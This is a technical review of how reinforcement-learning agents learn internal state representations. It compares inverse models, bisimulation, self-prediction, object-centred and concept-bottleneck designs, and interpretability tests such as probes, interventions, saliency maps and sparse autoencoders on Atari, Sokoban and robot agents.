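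The model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours, from recorded images and actions without rewards. To act, it receives an image of the goal and searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted final state is close to the goal's learned state. On Push-T it succeeded more often than DINO-WM, which uses a large fixed image encoder, and it planned up to 48 times faster. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm.

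LeWorldModel did worst relative to its rivals on the simplest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that the penalty is the cause, because the dot's position has only two dimensions but the penalty requires the encoder to produce variation in all 192 components of the state.

They also found that the model's prediction error rose significantly when an object jumped to a random place, but not when an object suddenly changed colour. This suggests that the state depends more on position than on colour. Yet a decoder could redraw the scene from the state, so the encoder had not discarded all information about the scene's appearance.

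V-JEPA 2-AC, from Meta (2025), applies self-prediction on a much larger scale. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The developers then froze the encoder and trained an action-conditioned predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. The system picked up and placed objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, again by planning towards images of the goal.

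### Why predictable distractors get in

Self-prediction discourages the encoder from storing anything it can't predict, such as random flicker on a television, but not a clock, which is perfectly predictable. Suppose the learned state has a single component whose variance must be 1, and that 10% of the variance in the gripper's next position is unpredictable. A component that tracks the gripper has a prediction error of at least 0.1, while one that tracks the clock has an error of 0, so minimising the loss selects the clock. With more components, the state can contain both, but nothing in the loss favours the gripper.

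A background that never changes is the most predictable distractor. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), Sobal and colleagues tested self-predictive encoders on a dot moving in front of background noise. The encoders captured the dot's position well when the noise changed at every step, but failed when the noise stayed fixed. The robotic priors had the same weakness with objects that stayed in place throughout an episode.

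Using an inverse model to prevent collapse removes some of the pressure to store irrelevant features such as a clock, because they don't help to identify the action. When Ivashkov and colleagues added a second dot that moved at random, the learned state ignored it. A dot that moved predictably would be a harder test, since the model could store it without making its predictions worse. Ivashkov and colleagues also warn that a biased policy can create distractors that correlate with its actions, which the encoder may then keep.

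Their model had the same encoder and predictor as LeWorldModel, but used the inverse model instead of the bell-curve penalty. The two did about equally well on three two-dimensional tasks, but on the cube task their model succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for LeWorldModel. This is good evidence for the inverse model on that task, although none of the four tasks had added distractors.

### Comparing the assumptions

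The table applies the three assumptions to the workbench, for a robot that is rewarded for pushing the box to the mark.

| Part of the scene | Inverse model | Bisimulation distance | Self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | Keeps | Keeps | Usually keeps |
| Box | Keeps reliably only over several steps | Keeps | Usually keeps |
| Painted mark | No reason to keep | Keeps | May keep |
| Clock | No reason to keep | Discards if the policy ignores it | May keep |
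| Random flicker | Discards | Discards if the policy ignores it | Discourages |

In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the bisimulation distance did not cope best with distractors, even though this reasoning suggests it should. They compared five methods based on such distances with two that don't use them, in 370 combinations of simulated robot tasks and distractors. DBC was consistently the worst of the seven. The stronger methods included DeepMDP, which predicts rewards and the next learned state without any distance loss, and a standard actor-critic agent with no extra loss.

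They measured the encoder directly by comparing two average distances between learned states. P is the average distance for observations of the same situation with different distractors, and N is the average for observations chosen at random.

denoising factor = (N − P) / (N + P)

An encoder that ignores distractors completely scores 1, and one with P = 1 and N = 3 scores 0.5. The researchers then trained separate encoders on data from the same kind of agent, so that only the loss differed. Encoders trained only on a distance loss filtered out some distractors, but those trained only on self-prediction filtered out more. Adding a distance loss to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement.

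Much of the difference between methods came from layer normalisation, which is unrelated to the three assumptions. It raised DeepMDP's score on one task from 168 to 926 out of 1,000. Gains attributed to a distance loss in earlier comparisons may therefore have come from normalisation or self-prediction instead.

Bisimulation may still be the right idea even if learning distances is a poor way to apply it. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies it without distances. Its method, VIBES, trains the learned state to predict the reward and the next learned state. A second network predicts the next learned state from the full history, and if it does better, the encoder has lost relevant information. The encoder also adds a fixed amount of noise to the state, which limits the state's capacity. This limit, rather than a penalty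 in the loss, pushes the encoder to drop distractors.

They tested it on six tasks with background videos, changing colours and a moving camera. The table shows average returns, out of a maximum of 1,000, with background videos that the agents had not seen in training.

| Method | What shapes the learned state | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | Reward, next state and comparison with the history | 701 |
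| VIBES without the comparison | Reward and next state | 606 |
| VIBES with reconstruction | Reward, next state and the image's pixels | 417 |
| CURL | Contrastive learning | 391 |
| DreamerV3 | Reward, next state and the image's pixels | 277 |
| DBC | Bisimulation distance, reward and next state | 68 |

The three versions of VIBES give the fairest comparison because they share most of their design. Requiring that the image can be reconstructed from the state lowered scores by almost 300 points on average, although it helped on one of the six tasks.

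Only VIBES, with or without the comparison, solved a task in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a randomly placed target. Freed and colleagues suggest that many other methods mainly represent what the agent's actions change and so leave out the target, as an inverse model would leave out the painted mark. They did not test this explanation, and several of the methods that failed do use rewards.

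A learned state full of distractors doesn't always make an agent perform worse. In two robot-arm tasks set in front of 88 different indoor scenes, DreamerV3 earned slightly more reward than VIBES, though the difference was not statistically significant and DreamerV3's network was three times as large. For each learned state, the researchers found the five most similar states from other episodes. With DreamerV3, about 41% of these came from the same scene, compared with 8% or less for VIBES and about 1% expected if the scene had no effect on similarity. Comparing the agents' rewards would not have revealed that DreamerV3 organised its state largely by the background scene.

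### New rewards and readable components

A state that keeps only what is relevant to one reward may be useless for another. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES must relearn its representation whenever the reward changes. Methods that never use rewards avoid this problem. LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC can plan towards any goal that an image can show, provided the encoder has kept the information that distinguishes that goal from others.

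Inverse models fall in between, since their states suit any task that depends only on what the agent controls. In one experiment by Lamb and colleagues, the agent controlled one of nine identical figures in nine mazes, and some actions sent it back to the start. It used its learned state to plan routes to places it had rarely visited, and reached all 68 positions. Agents with an autoencoder or a contrastive encoder reached 20. But none of these studies trained all three kinds of encoder on one task and then changed the reward, so we don't know how much worse each would perform after the change.

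Echchahed and Castro describe one attempt to combine the advantages, called "action-bisimulation" distance. It replaces the difference in reward with a difference based on an inverse model, so it needs no rewards. But like any method based on control, it may leave out a target that the agent can't move.

None of the three assumptions is enough on its own to make individual components readable. A distance loss and self-prediction with a bell-curve penalty both score a learned state and a rotated copy of it equally, as the robotic priors do. The inverse model of Ivashkov and colleagues produced a tidy map of the dot's position, but for a two-jointed arm it spread the two angles across four components.

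The multi-step method is easier to inspect because its state is one item from a short list. An analyst can display the images for each item and map which actions lead from one item to another. This works for nine arm positions or 68 squares of a maze, but the list soon becomes too long if the robot also has to track several boxes.

Discarding information can also make familiar descriptions of an agent wrong. On the reaching task, VIBES learned similar states for situations that differed only by a rotation of the arm and target together. This is efficient because the same joint movements work in all of them. But the agent's state appears to record the target's position relative to the arm, not the position of either in the room, so it may be false to say that "the arm turned because the target was on the left".

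## Assumptions about objects, factors and human concepts

Most of the assumptions discussed so far determine what information a learned state contains, but not whether its components match concepts people use. A person watching Pong sees a ball and two paddles, knows that moving one paddle leaves the other where it is, and can describe all of this in words. Researchers have tried to build each part of this understanding into agents, hoping to get states that people can understand and that help agents in new situations.

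### Objects and relations

An object-centred state has a separate group of numbers, often called a slot, for each object. A slot might contain the object's position, size and colour. A relational state adds facts about several objects, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle, and a symbolic state expresses such facts in logic. Glanois and colleagues describe a large literature in which designers supply this structure and use it to define rewards and policies. They expect such inputs to speed up learning and to transfer better to new tasks.

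An agent can also learn to find the objects. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) uses a method called SPACE, which divides the image into cells. For each cell, the encoder outputs whether an object is present, where it is and a code for its appearance. A separate part of the model encodes the background, and training minimises the error in reconstructing the image. Two extra losses add assumptions about objects. One is that objects move, so motion between images helps to locate them. The other is that objects persist, so an object should have similar appearance codes in successive images. A clustering algorithm then uses these codes to sort the objects into types.

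This worked best in the Atari game Boxing and slightly less well in Pong, where the encoder often failed to find the ball. It worked worst in Skiing, where the system classified many trees as the player, so an explanation of the agent's behaviour that mentioned "the player" would sometimes have referred to a tree.

### Factors with separate mechanisms

Causal representation learning assumes that the world consists of factors that each change through their own mechanism, and that one event directly changes only a few of them. Switching on a lamp above the robot's workbench, for example, doesn't move the box.

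BISCUIT, introduced by Lippe and colleagues in 2023, applies this idea to videos of an agent at work. According to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), BISCUIT assumes that at each step the agent either interacts with a factor or does not. The encoder gives each factor its own set of components. A small network uses the previous state and the action to predict whether the agent interacts with each factor. Training fits these predictions along with the images and doesn't require labels for which factors the agent touched.

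The proof that BISCUIT recovers the factors requires each one to have a distinct pattern of interactions. With n factors, the agent needs at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 different actions, which is 5 for 8 factors and 11 for 1,000. It does not need a separate action for each factor because k yes-or-no interactions can form 2^k different patterns. But like the selectivity objective in the previous section, BISCUIT cannot separate factors that always respond to the same actions in the same situations.

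### Symmetries of action

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, proposed the first formal definition of a disentangled state, based on transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the rest alone. In mathematics, a group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. Suppose the world's transformations split into groups G₁, …, G_n, such as horizontal and vertical movements, and let f map the true state w to the learned state. The definition has two main requirements:

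- f(g · w) = g · f(w) for every transformation g, so changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then changing the learned state.
- The learned state has parts Z₁, …, Z_n, and the transformations in G_i change only Z_i.

In the earlier gripper example, height and opening meet the second requirement, but the mixed components u and v do not, because raising the gripper changes both.

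Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that still images are not enough to learn such a state. Suppose an action changes an object's colour, and the colour cycles from red to green to blue in one world and from red to blue to green in another. Both worlds produce the same still images, but the action has different effects, so the learner has to see what happens when the agent acts. This adds to the earlier result that separate observations cannot determine which components are right.

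They also showed that the most natural state may not be the most convenient one. Their test world was a grid whose edges join up, so that an agent leaving on the right reappears on the left. With ten columns numbered 0 to 9, moving right usually adds 1 but takes the agent from 9 back to 0, which no single linear rule can describe. If the learned state places the columns around a circle, every move to the right is the same linear operation, a rotation by 36 degrees. But a position on a circle needs two numbers, so the agent's position on the grid needs four instead of two.

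A model trained on still images ignored two of its four components, while one trained on transitions learned the circular state. The second model learned how each action worked, but the researchers had already divided the state by specifying that left and right could change only the first two components and that up and down could change only the other two.

The definition also excludes actions that cannot be undone, such as eating an item. It even excludes moving a Pong paddle up, because a paddle at the top of the screen and one just below it both end up at the top. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2025) extends both requirements to actions of this kind. The paper is theoretical and does not train any agents.

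### A policy with named steps

A more direct way to get meaningful components is to choose them in advance. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from its input and then uses only those concepts to produce its output. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* applied this to agents in 2024 with a design called SCoBots, which chooses an action in three steps:

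1. An object extractor turns the latest images into a list of objects. Each has a type, a current and a previous position, a size, a colour and an orientation.
2. Fixed functions compute relations from this list, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree chooses the action from the relations and, if needed, the objects' own properties.

Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so the researchers first trained a small neural network for the third step, using PPO, and then copied it into a tree with VIPER. In Skiing, the player must pass between pairs of flags. At one moment, the tree steered right because the player's horizontal distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels. A person can check each part of this explanation against the screen.

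The design also lets people intervene. They can delete a concept, which is how the researchers stopped the Pong agent from following the opponent's paddle. They can also write extra rewards in terms of the concepts:

extra reward = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …

Here each g is a relation and each α is a weight that the person chooses. In Kangaroo, agents earned more by punching monkeys than by rescuing the young kangaroo, so they stayed on the bottom floor. The agent completed the level when given an extra reward based on the distance to the young kangaroo.

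SCoBots beat agents trained on pixels in five of nine Atari games and did about as well in the other four. But people had guided the SCoBots by removing irrelevant concepts and, in some games, adding rewards that the pixel agents did not receive. In Skiing, the guided SCoBot matched human scores, while both the pixel agent and an unguided SCoBot did worse than random play. The results show that a policy with named steps can play these games well, but they do not show that the bottleneck itself improved play.

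Removing the relations made the decision trees worse in six of the nine games, but affected the neural networks noticeably in only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, but a tree that compares one number at a time with a threshold can only approximate it. Readable policies like these trees therefore depend more than opaque ones on the state including such relations explicitly.

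### Replacing given objects with learned ones

The objects in these experiments were read from the game's memory, almost without error. To imitate a real detector, the researchers made 5% of detections fail and added random errors of about three pixels to positions. The neural-network version still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. Grandien and colleagues then ran a harder test with objects from SPACE and a set of if-then rules instead of a tree. The table shows average rewards over five episodes for agents with the full list of relations and a policy network with two hidden layers.

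| Input and policy | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, neural network | 16.4 | 90.3 |
| True objects, neural network | 17.4 | 93.0 |
| Learned objects, neural network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| True objects, rules | 4.8 | 91.2 |
| Learned objects, rules | −7.6 | 51.8 |

Most of the loss came from replacing the true objects with learned ones in Boxing, and from replacing the network with rules in Pong. A shorter list of relations raised the last Pong score to 14.4 but lowered the last Boxing score to 37.8, so no single version did well in both games. Grandien and colleagues conclude that separate steps make the agent easier to inspect and improve, but can let errors accumulate between them.

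### Choosing which concepts to use

Someone also has to decide which concepts the policy receives. For Pong, Raman and colleagues started with 228 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the paddle is above a certain height. A policy that used them all would be hard to read. Their algorithm, decision-relevant selection, picks a smaller number k as follows:

1. It runs an ordinary trained policy and records the states visited, with estimates of the value of each action.
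2. For each pair of states, it computes D, the largest difference in the value of any action.
3. It searches for the k concepts that give the smallest total D over all pairs of states they fail to tell apart. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the policy takes different actions.

A new policy then learns to act using only these concepts. In the earlier loop of four states, the algorithm would choose parity, because it merges only states with identical values.

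The researchers compared the algorithm with three simpler methods, including random choice, and let each select a quarter of the candidate concepts. When the agent received the true value of every concept, it earned the most reward with decision-relevant selection in four of five environments, but did poorly with it in the fifth, Pong. The lead over the next-best method was 159% in balancing a pole, 44% in controlling a simulated patient's blood glucose, 28% in a grid world with a locked door and 5% in Boxing.

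In practice, a network has to predict the concepts from images and sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a concept differs between two states and the network is right 95% of the time. Its two predictions differ if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. At 85% accuracy, this falls to 0.745. With predicted concepts, the algorithm or a variant that allows for such errors was best or close to best in all four environments tested, including Pong. However, keeping the list of concepts short and readable can greatly reduce performance. On the pole task, two concepts limited the score to 38 out of 100 however accurate they were, while three concepts gave 77 at 95% accuracy.

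People can also correct mistaken concepts while the agent is running. When the researchers corrected a random half of them, policies with the selected concepts outperformed the best alternative by 87% in the grid world and 40% on the pole task, but by only 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing.

Raman and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the k concepts with the lowest possible abstraction error, the quantity in the earlier bound on lost reward. But the proof assumes a rule that pairs with a larger D must be separated first. They left this rule out of their experiments because it was too pessimistic, so the guarantee does not cover the version that produced these results.

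In another test, on photographs of birds, the algorithm chose the same 112 of 312 concepts that people had chosen by hand. Ranking the concepts by how much they varied gave the same list, so this test is little evidence of the value of the more elaborate algorithm.

### States with some labels, or none

A simulator knows the true state of its world, so it can provide labels during training even if the finished agent will see only images. Lanier, Xu and colleagues, in *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, use these labels to train an encoder that predicts named quantities, such as a cart's position and speed. The policy acts on the predictions, and both parts learn together:

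L = L_reinforcement + λ L_labels

The weight λ determines how much the labels count. If the agent fails, a designer can check whether it misidentified the state or identified it correctly but chose a bad action.

The named quantities are sometimes not enough, so a version of the method adds K unlabelled numbers trained only on reward. In five of the six tasks, the agent without these numbers learned faster than agents trained on images alone, and adding them rarely helped. Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to climb a hill, was an exception. An ordinary image-based agent did as well on this task as one given the true state. The agent with only named quantities did worse, but improved when two unlabelled numbers were added. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that as K grows, the named quantities explain less of the agent's behaviour.

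They measure interpretability by how closely the learned state matches the true one. On one version of the pole task, the average squared error was 0.20 for an agent trained with labels and 56 for an image-based agent. The image-based agent's state could contain the right information and still have a large error, because nothing in its training fixed the order or scale of the state's components. A probe would be a fairer test of whether the information is there.

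Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, learn concepts without any labels, for teams of agents that each see only part of a battle in the strategy game StarCraft. Each agent turns its history into a fixed number of concepts. For each concept, the network produces one vector for "present" and one for "absent" and mixes them according to a probability p:

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

The agent then computes the value of each action from a weighted sum of these vectors. Extra losses train the concepts to reconstruct the agent's observation and the state of the whole battle, and to predict the next concepts.

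The method won over 90% of games in a battle of eight units against nine, one of the hardest in the benchmark. Its performance in this battle dropped sharply with 8 concepts. Using 24 concepts gave the best results in complex battles but made little difference in small ones. The agents also received an extra reward for reaching situations in which the next concepts were hard to predict. Without this reward, they got stuck in poor strategies, so the concepts alone do not explain the win rate.

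The researchers name the concepts only after training. They measure how strongly each concept affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as the state of a particular enemy, and match each part to one concept. In one game, the concept matched to a certain enemy became much more active just as the team began a counter-attack. But the procedure always assigns a concept to each part, however poor the fit. It also measures the effect on the reconstruction rather than on the agent's choice of action, so a concept could match an enemy well but hardly influence the decision.

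### Information that leaks past the names

A concept can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a Pong agent's encoder represents the concept "the ball is above the paddle" as a number between 0 and 1. Training might lead the encoder to output 0.91 when the opponent is near the top of the screen and 0.97 when it is near the bottom. A person would read both as "yes", but the policy could use the difference to track the opponent.

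*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the task. Leakage about the task occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, Y is the correct output and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by its effect on accuracy. If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and a model reaches 88%, the leakage is 8 percentage points. Correcting a concept by hand can then make such a model less accurate, because the correction removes the hidden information too.

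Training the concepts and the task together makes leakage more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports significant leakage from joint training even when the concepts were uncorrelated. One proposed cause is that the bottleneck is too small for the task, so training puts the missing information into the existing concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, rounding each concept to yes or no before using it.

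*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that predicts the class only from its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The paper's own model passed. A competing model whose concept scores came from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, leaked strongly because its final layer could infer the class from the exact scores.

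These experiments concern image classification, but they suggest where leakage might occur in agents. SCoBots can leak little because fixed functions compute their relations from objects in the game's memory. Raman and colleagues' policies receive only yes-or-no values. Lanier and colleagues train the state predictor partly for reward, so its named quantities could pick up other information, and their K unlabelled numbers carry information outside the named quantities. The usual definition of leakage does not apply to the StarCraft agents because there are no true concepts to compare with.

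Even without leakage, the named concepts may not be enough for the task. SCoBots describe objects and the relations between them, but Ms. Pac-Man also requires the agent to find its way through a maze, a problem the researchers left for future work.

### Readable rules over unnamed features

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) make the policy readable but not the state. They reduced the images of several games to 16 features each and copied trained policies into decision trees over these features. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees earned almost exactly as much reward as the PPO and deep Q-network policies they copied. One explanation of a move is that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, so the agent takes action 7.

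The same method also produced a tree for a simulated moon landing, where the inputs are physical quantities. One explanation from this tree is that the craft fired its main engine because it was falling faster than a certain speed and not rotating much. Both trees are easy to follow, but readers can learn about the agent's situation only from the second.

Qian and colleagues list the features' lack of meaning as a limitation and plan to use models trained on images and text to find meaningful ones. They also asked 50 people to work out which action a Ms. Pac-Man tree would choose. Participants received the values of numbered features, so they could answer correctly by comparing numbers without knowing what any feature stood for. Success therefore shows that people can carry out the tree's computation, but doesn't show that they understand why the agent moved.

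### Built-in structure or broad pretraining

Instead of designing this structure, researchers can train an encoder on a very large and varied dataset and hope that useful features emerge. Supporters of built-in structure can point to Raman and colleagues' results, in which well-chosen concepts made policies better as well as easier to correct. LeWorldModel (2026), described in the previous section, also shows that a small model with suitable training losses can compete with a large pretrained image encoder. But neither its losses nor its architecture divides the world into objects, so this result supports the use of assumptions in general more than assumptions about objects.

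Broad pretraining has worked better in unfamiliar surroundings. V-JEPA 2-AC (2025), for example, learned mostly from internet video and could handle objects in laboratories it had never seen. In the language model described earlier (2026), most of the features active after reinforcement learning also came from pretraining. Neither system needed a designer to list the relevant objects, and such a list would be very hard to write for an agent that repairs software.

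These studies do not settle the dispute because none compares an object-based state with a broadly pretrained one on the same task and data. They also measure different things, since the pretraining results concern performance in new situations, while the strongest argument for a designed bottleneck is that people can read and correct it. SCoBots achieved this with nearly perfect object detection in simple games, and the loss in Boxing shows how much can depend on the detector.

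Some researchers combine the two approaches by using pretrained models to supply the structure. Raman and colleagues note that language models can generate the candidate concepts from which their algorithm selects. This saves labour and may cover situations that a designer would overlook. But the leaking image classifier also took its concepts from a pretrained model, so even when such a model gives a concept a plausible name, the policy may still use more than the name describes.

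## Testing whether a learned state means what it appears to mean

Suppose an analyst finds a component of a Pong agent's learned state that rises and falls with the ball, and concludes that the paddle moved up because the ball was rising. This explanation makes three assumptions, each of which needs its own test: that the learned state contains the ball's height, that the policy uses it to choose the move, and that the component would still track the ball if the game changed.

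| Question | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the quantity present? | Train a probe to read it from the learned state | Whether the policy uses it |
| Does the policy use it? | Change it inside the network and observe the agent's actions | Whether it means the same elsewhere |
| Does its meaning hold in new situations? | Repeat the tests in altered environments | Situations nobody has tried |

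A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the network's activations and picks the answer with the highest score. It can mislead by working out the answer itself from raw information, so researchers compare it with a probe that receives only the observation. It can also mislead by detecting something that merely correlates with the quantity being tested for. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a correlation of 0.996, so a component that tracked only the paddle would explain about 99% of the variation in the ball's height (0.996² ≈ 0.992). A probe would therefore appear to find the ball's height even in an agent that ignored the ball.

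Interventions should also be compared with random changes of similar size, because a large enough change to a network's activations may alter the agent's behaviour whatever its direction. An intervention supports the proposed meaning only if it has a larger effect than the random changes.

### Early studies of Atari agents

The first attempts to read the learned states of deep agents mapped them. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) used t-SNE to place the high-dimensional last-layer activations of deep Q-networks on a flat map, with similar activations close together. According to Rudin and colleagues, the result showed that the network had discovered hierarchical structures on its own. A follow-up, *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), clustered the points on such maps and modelled how the agent moved between clusters in two Atari games, but did not finish comparing its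 models quantitatively.

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, point out that Atari games have fixed scenes, so two states may be close together on a map of learned states because the network represents them as the same kind of situation, or only because their images have similar pixels. The map's layout also changes with the random seed, and researchers had to define features by hand for each game before they could interpret the map.

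Probes made it possible to measure whether a representation contains a given quantity. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), Anand and colleagues identified which bytes of the console's memory held quantities such as the player's position, the positions of small objects and the score, for 22 games. This let them train a linear classifier to read each quantity from an encoder's output and compare encoders by their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall. But an encoder can score well by recording quantities that the policy ignores, such as a clock.

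Saliency maps, the heat maps mentioned in earlier sections, seem to show more directly what an agent uses, since many are made by blurring or masking part of the image and measuring how much the network's output changes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to make claims about agents, with 46 claims between them. Every claim treated the highlighted regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental support.

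Atrey and colleagues then tested a well-known claim about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top rows. Heat maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers altered the game's state to mirror the bricks, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle. If the agent recognised tunnels as such, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel to its new position, but it did not.

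This rules out the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, although it might still aim at them in the places where it usually makes them. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but do not establish explanations. One reason is that blurring a region produces an image the game could never show, so the network's response may reveal little about normal play.

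### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The most complete evidence so far comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent agent that had learned the game without being given a model of its rules. The agent performs three rounds of internal computation before each move, and each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board.

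The researchers guessed that the agent might represent two facts about each square, namely the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Both facts concern the future, so they aren't visible on the board. Probes that received only the 32 numbers for a single square still predicted these facts far better than probes that received the raw board, so the agent had already computed most of what the probes needed. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if it was still working out a plan.

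To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They changed the activations g for selected squares by adding the probe's own weights for the desired answer:

g′ = g + w

On the short route they added the weights for "never", and at the start of the long route they added those for the direction of travel. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates over 200 levels of each type: 25 hand-made levels, each in eight orientations.

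| Layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes of similar size succeeded up to a third of the time, so the comparison is necessary. The evidence is weakest for boxes in the first layer and strongest in the third.

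Bush and colleagues also decoded plans in unfamiliar levels, including levels with extra boxes, with walls that appeared and disappeared, and with no player on the board. They gave examples rather than measured success rates, so the evidence that the learned state keeps its meaning in new situations is weaker than the evidence from interventions that the agent uses it.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that a similar network stored its plans in an even simpler form. The network has 96 channels, each with one number per square. They inspected every channel and identified 59 that represented future movement, such as "a box on this square will go right". Another 16 represented the next action or the locations of objects, and they could not label the remaining 21.

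The labels were tested by erasing what a channel had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute the channel from the current observation. Erasing the 59 movement channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen movement channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference doesn't come only from the number of channels erased.

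Editing the channels also changed the agent's next move more reliably than editing along a probe's direction. Channel edits succeeded 86.3% of the time for box movement and 53.2% for agent movement, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for probe edits. The highest rate, 99.7%, came from editing the channels that pass the chosen action to the output. These channels explain the least, because they carry the decision after the network has made it, so how well an edit controls an agent is a poor measure of how much it explains.

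The labels led to an understanding of the mechanism. Some of the network's weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, while others stop it at walls. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that stronger path-extending weights would keep longer plans stable. Multiplying those weights by 1.4 enabled the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level. This is only one level, but using an interpretation to make a successful change in a new situation is a stronger test than checking that it fits recorded play.

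Sokoban also made the search easier than it would be elsewhere. The researchers knew which facts a planner would need, and they knew where to look for each one because the network's layout matches the squares of the board.

### Clusters and sparse features

For most agents, nobody can list the right concepts in advance, so researchers use a second model to find candidates. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal trained a small network alongside a PPO agent to place the agent's learned states on a two-dimensional map and divide them into clusters. They used Procgen games, where the scenery changes from level to level, so that clusters would be less likely to result from similar pixels. In the game Ninja, clusters grouped successive moments in which the agent was doing the same kind of thing, even in levels that looked different.

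They compared their map with t-SNE on about 25,000 states from CoinRun. The t-SNE layout changed drastically when they removed half the states or used a different random seed, while theirs stayed the same. This stability is useful but unsurprising, because a trained network always puts the same state in the same place. The stability doesn't show that a second agent, trained from scratch, would have the same clusters. The added losses also pull the agent's states into tighter groups, so the method partly creates the structure it displays.

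Researchers earlier used sparse autoencoders to track a language model's features during training, and have also begun to apply them to game and robot policies. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies one to an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules decides which bucket accepts each shape, and the agent is told only whether each move was accepted. It typically tries one rule and switches to the other after a rejection.

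For each shape and bucket, the researchers selected features that, when active, matched the agent's choice at least 80% of the time. At least one of a shape's selected features was active in 79% of the decisions where the agent chose that shape, and the figure for buckets was 100%. But when any of a bucket's selected features was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time, because the features' errors add up. The autoencoder was also trained to predict the agent's action scores, which makes features that match actions more likely. The matches show that information about the choice is present, but the researchers did not change the features to see whether the agent would act differently.

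Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, did make such changes, in models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They first replaced the activations of one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot continue. In one layer of a model called OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations, yet the success rate fell from 68% to 0%. In OpenVLA's last layer, it captured 99.5% and the success rate was 34.8%. A second model, π0.5, still succeeded at least 95% of the time, whichever of the tested layers was replaced.

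Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models produce movements. OpenVLA encodes each movement as seven values, each chosen from 256 options, so a small error can change a choice, and the errors compound as the robot moves. An analyst who described OpenVLA by its sparse features could be describing a reconstruction that nearly matches the model's activations but doesn't let the robot do the task.

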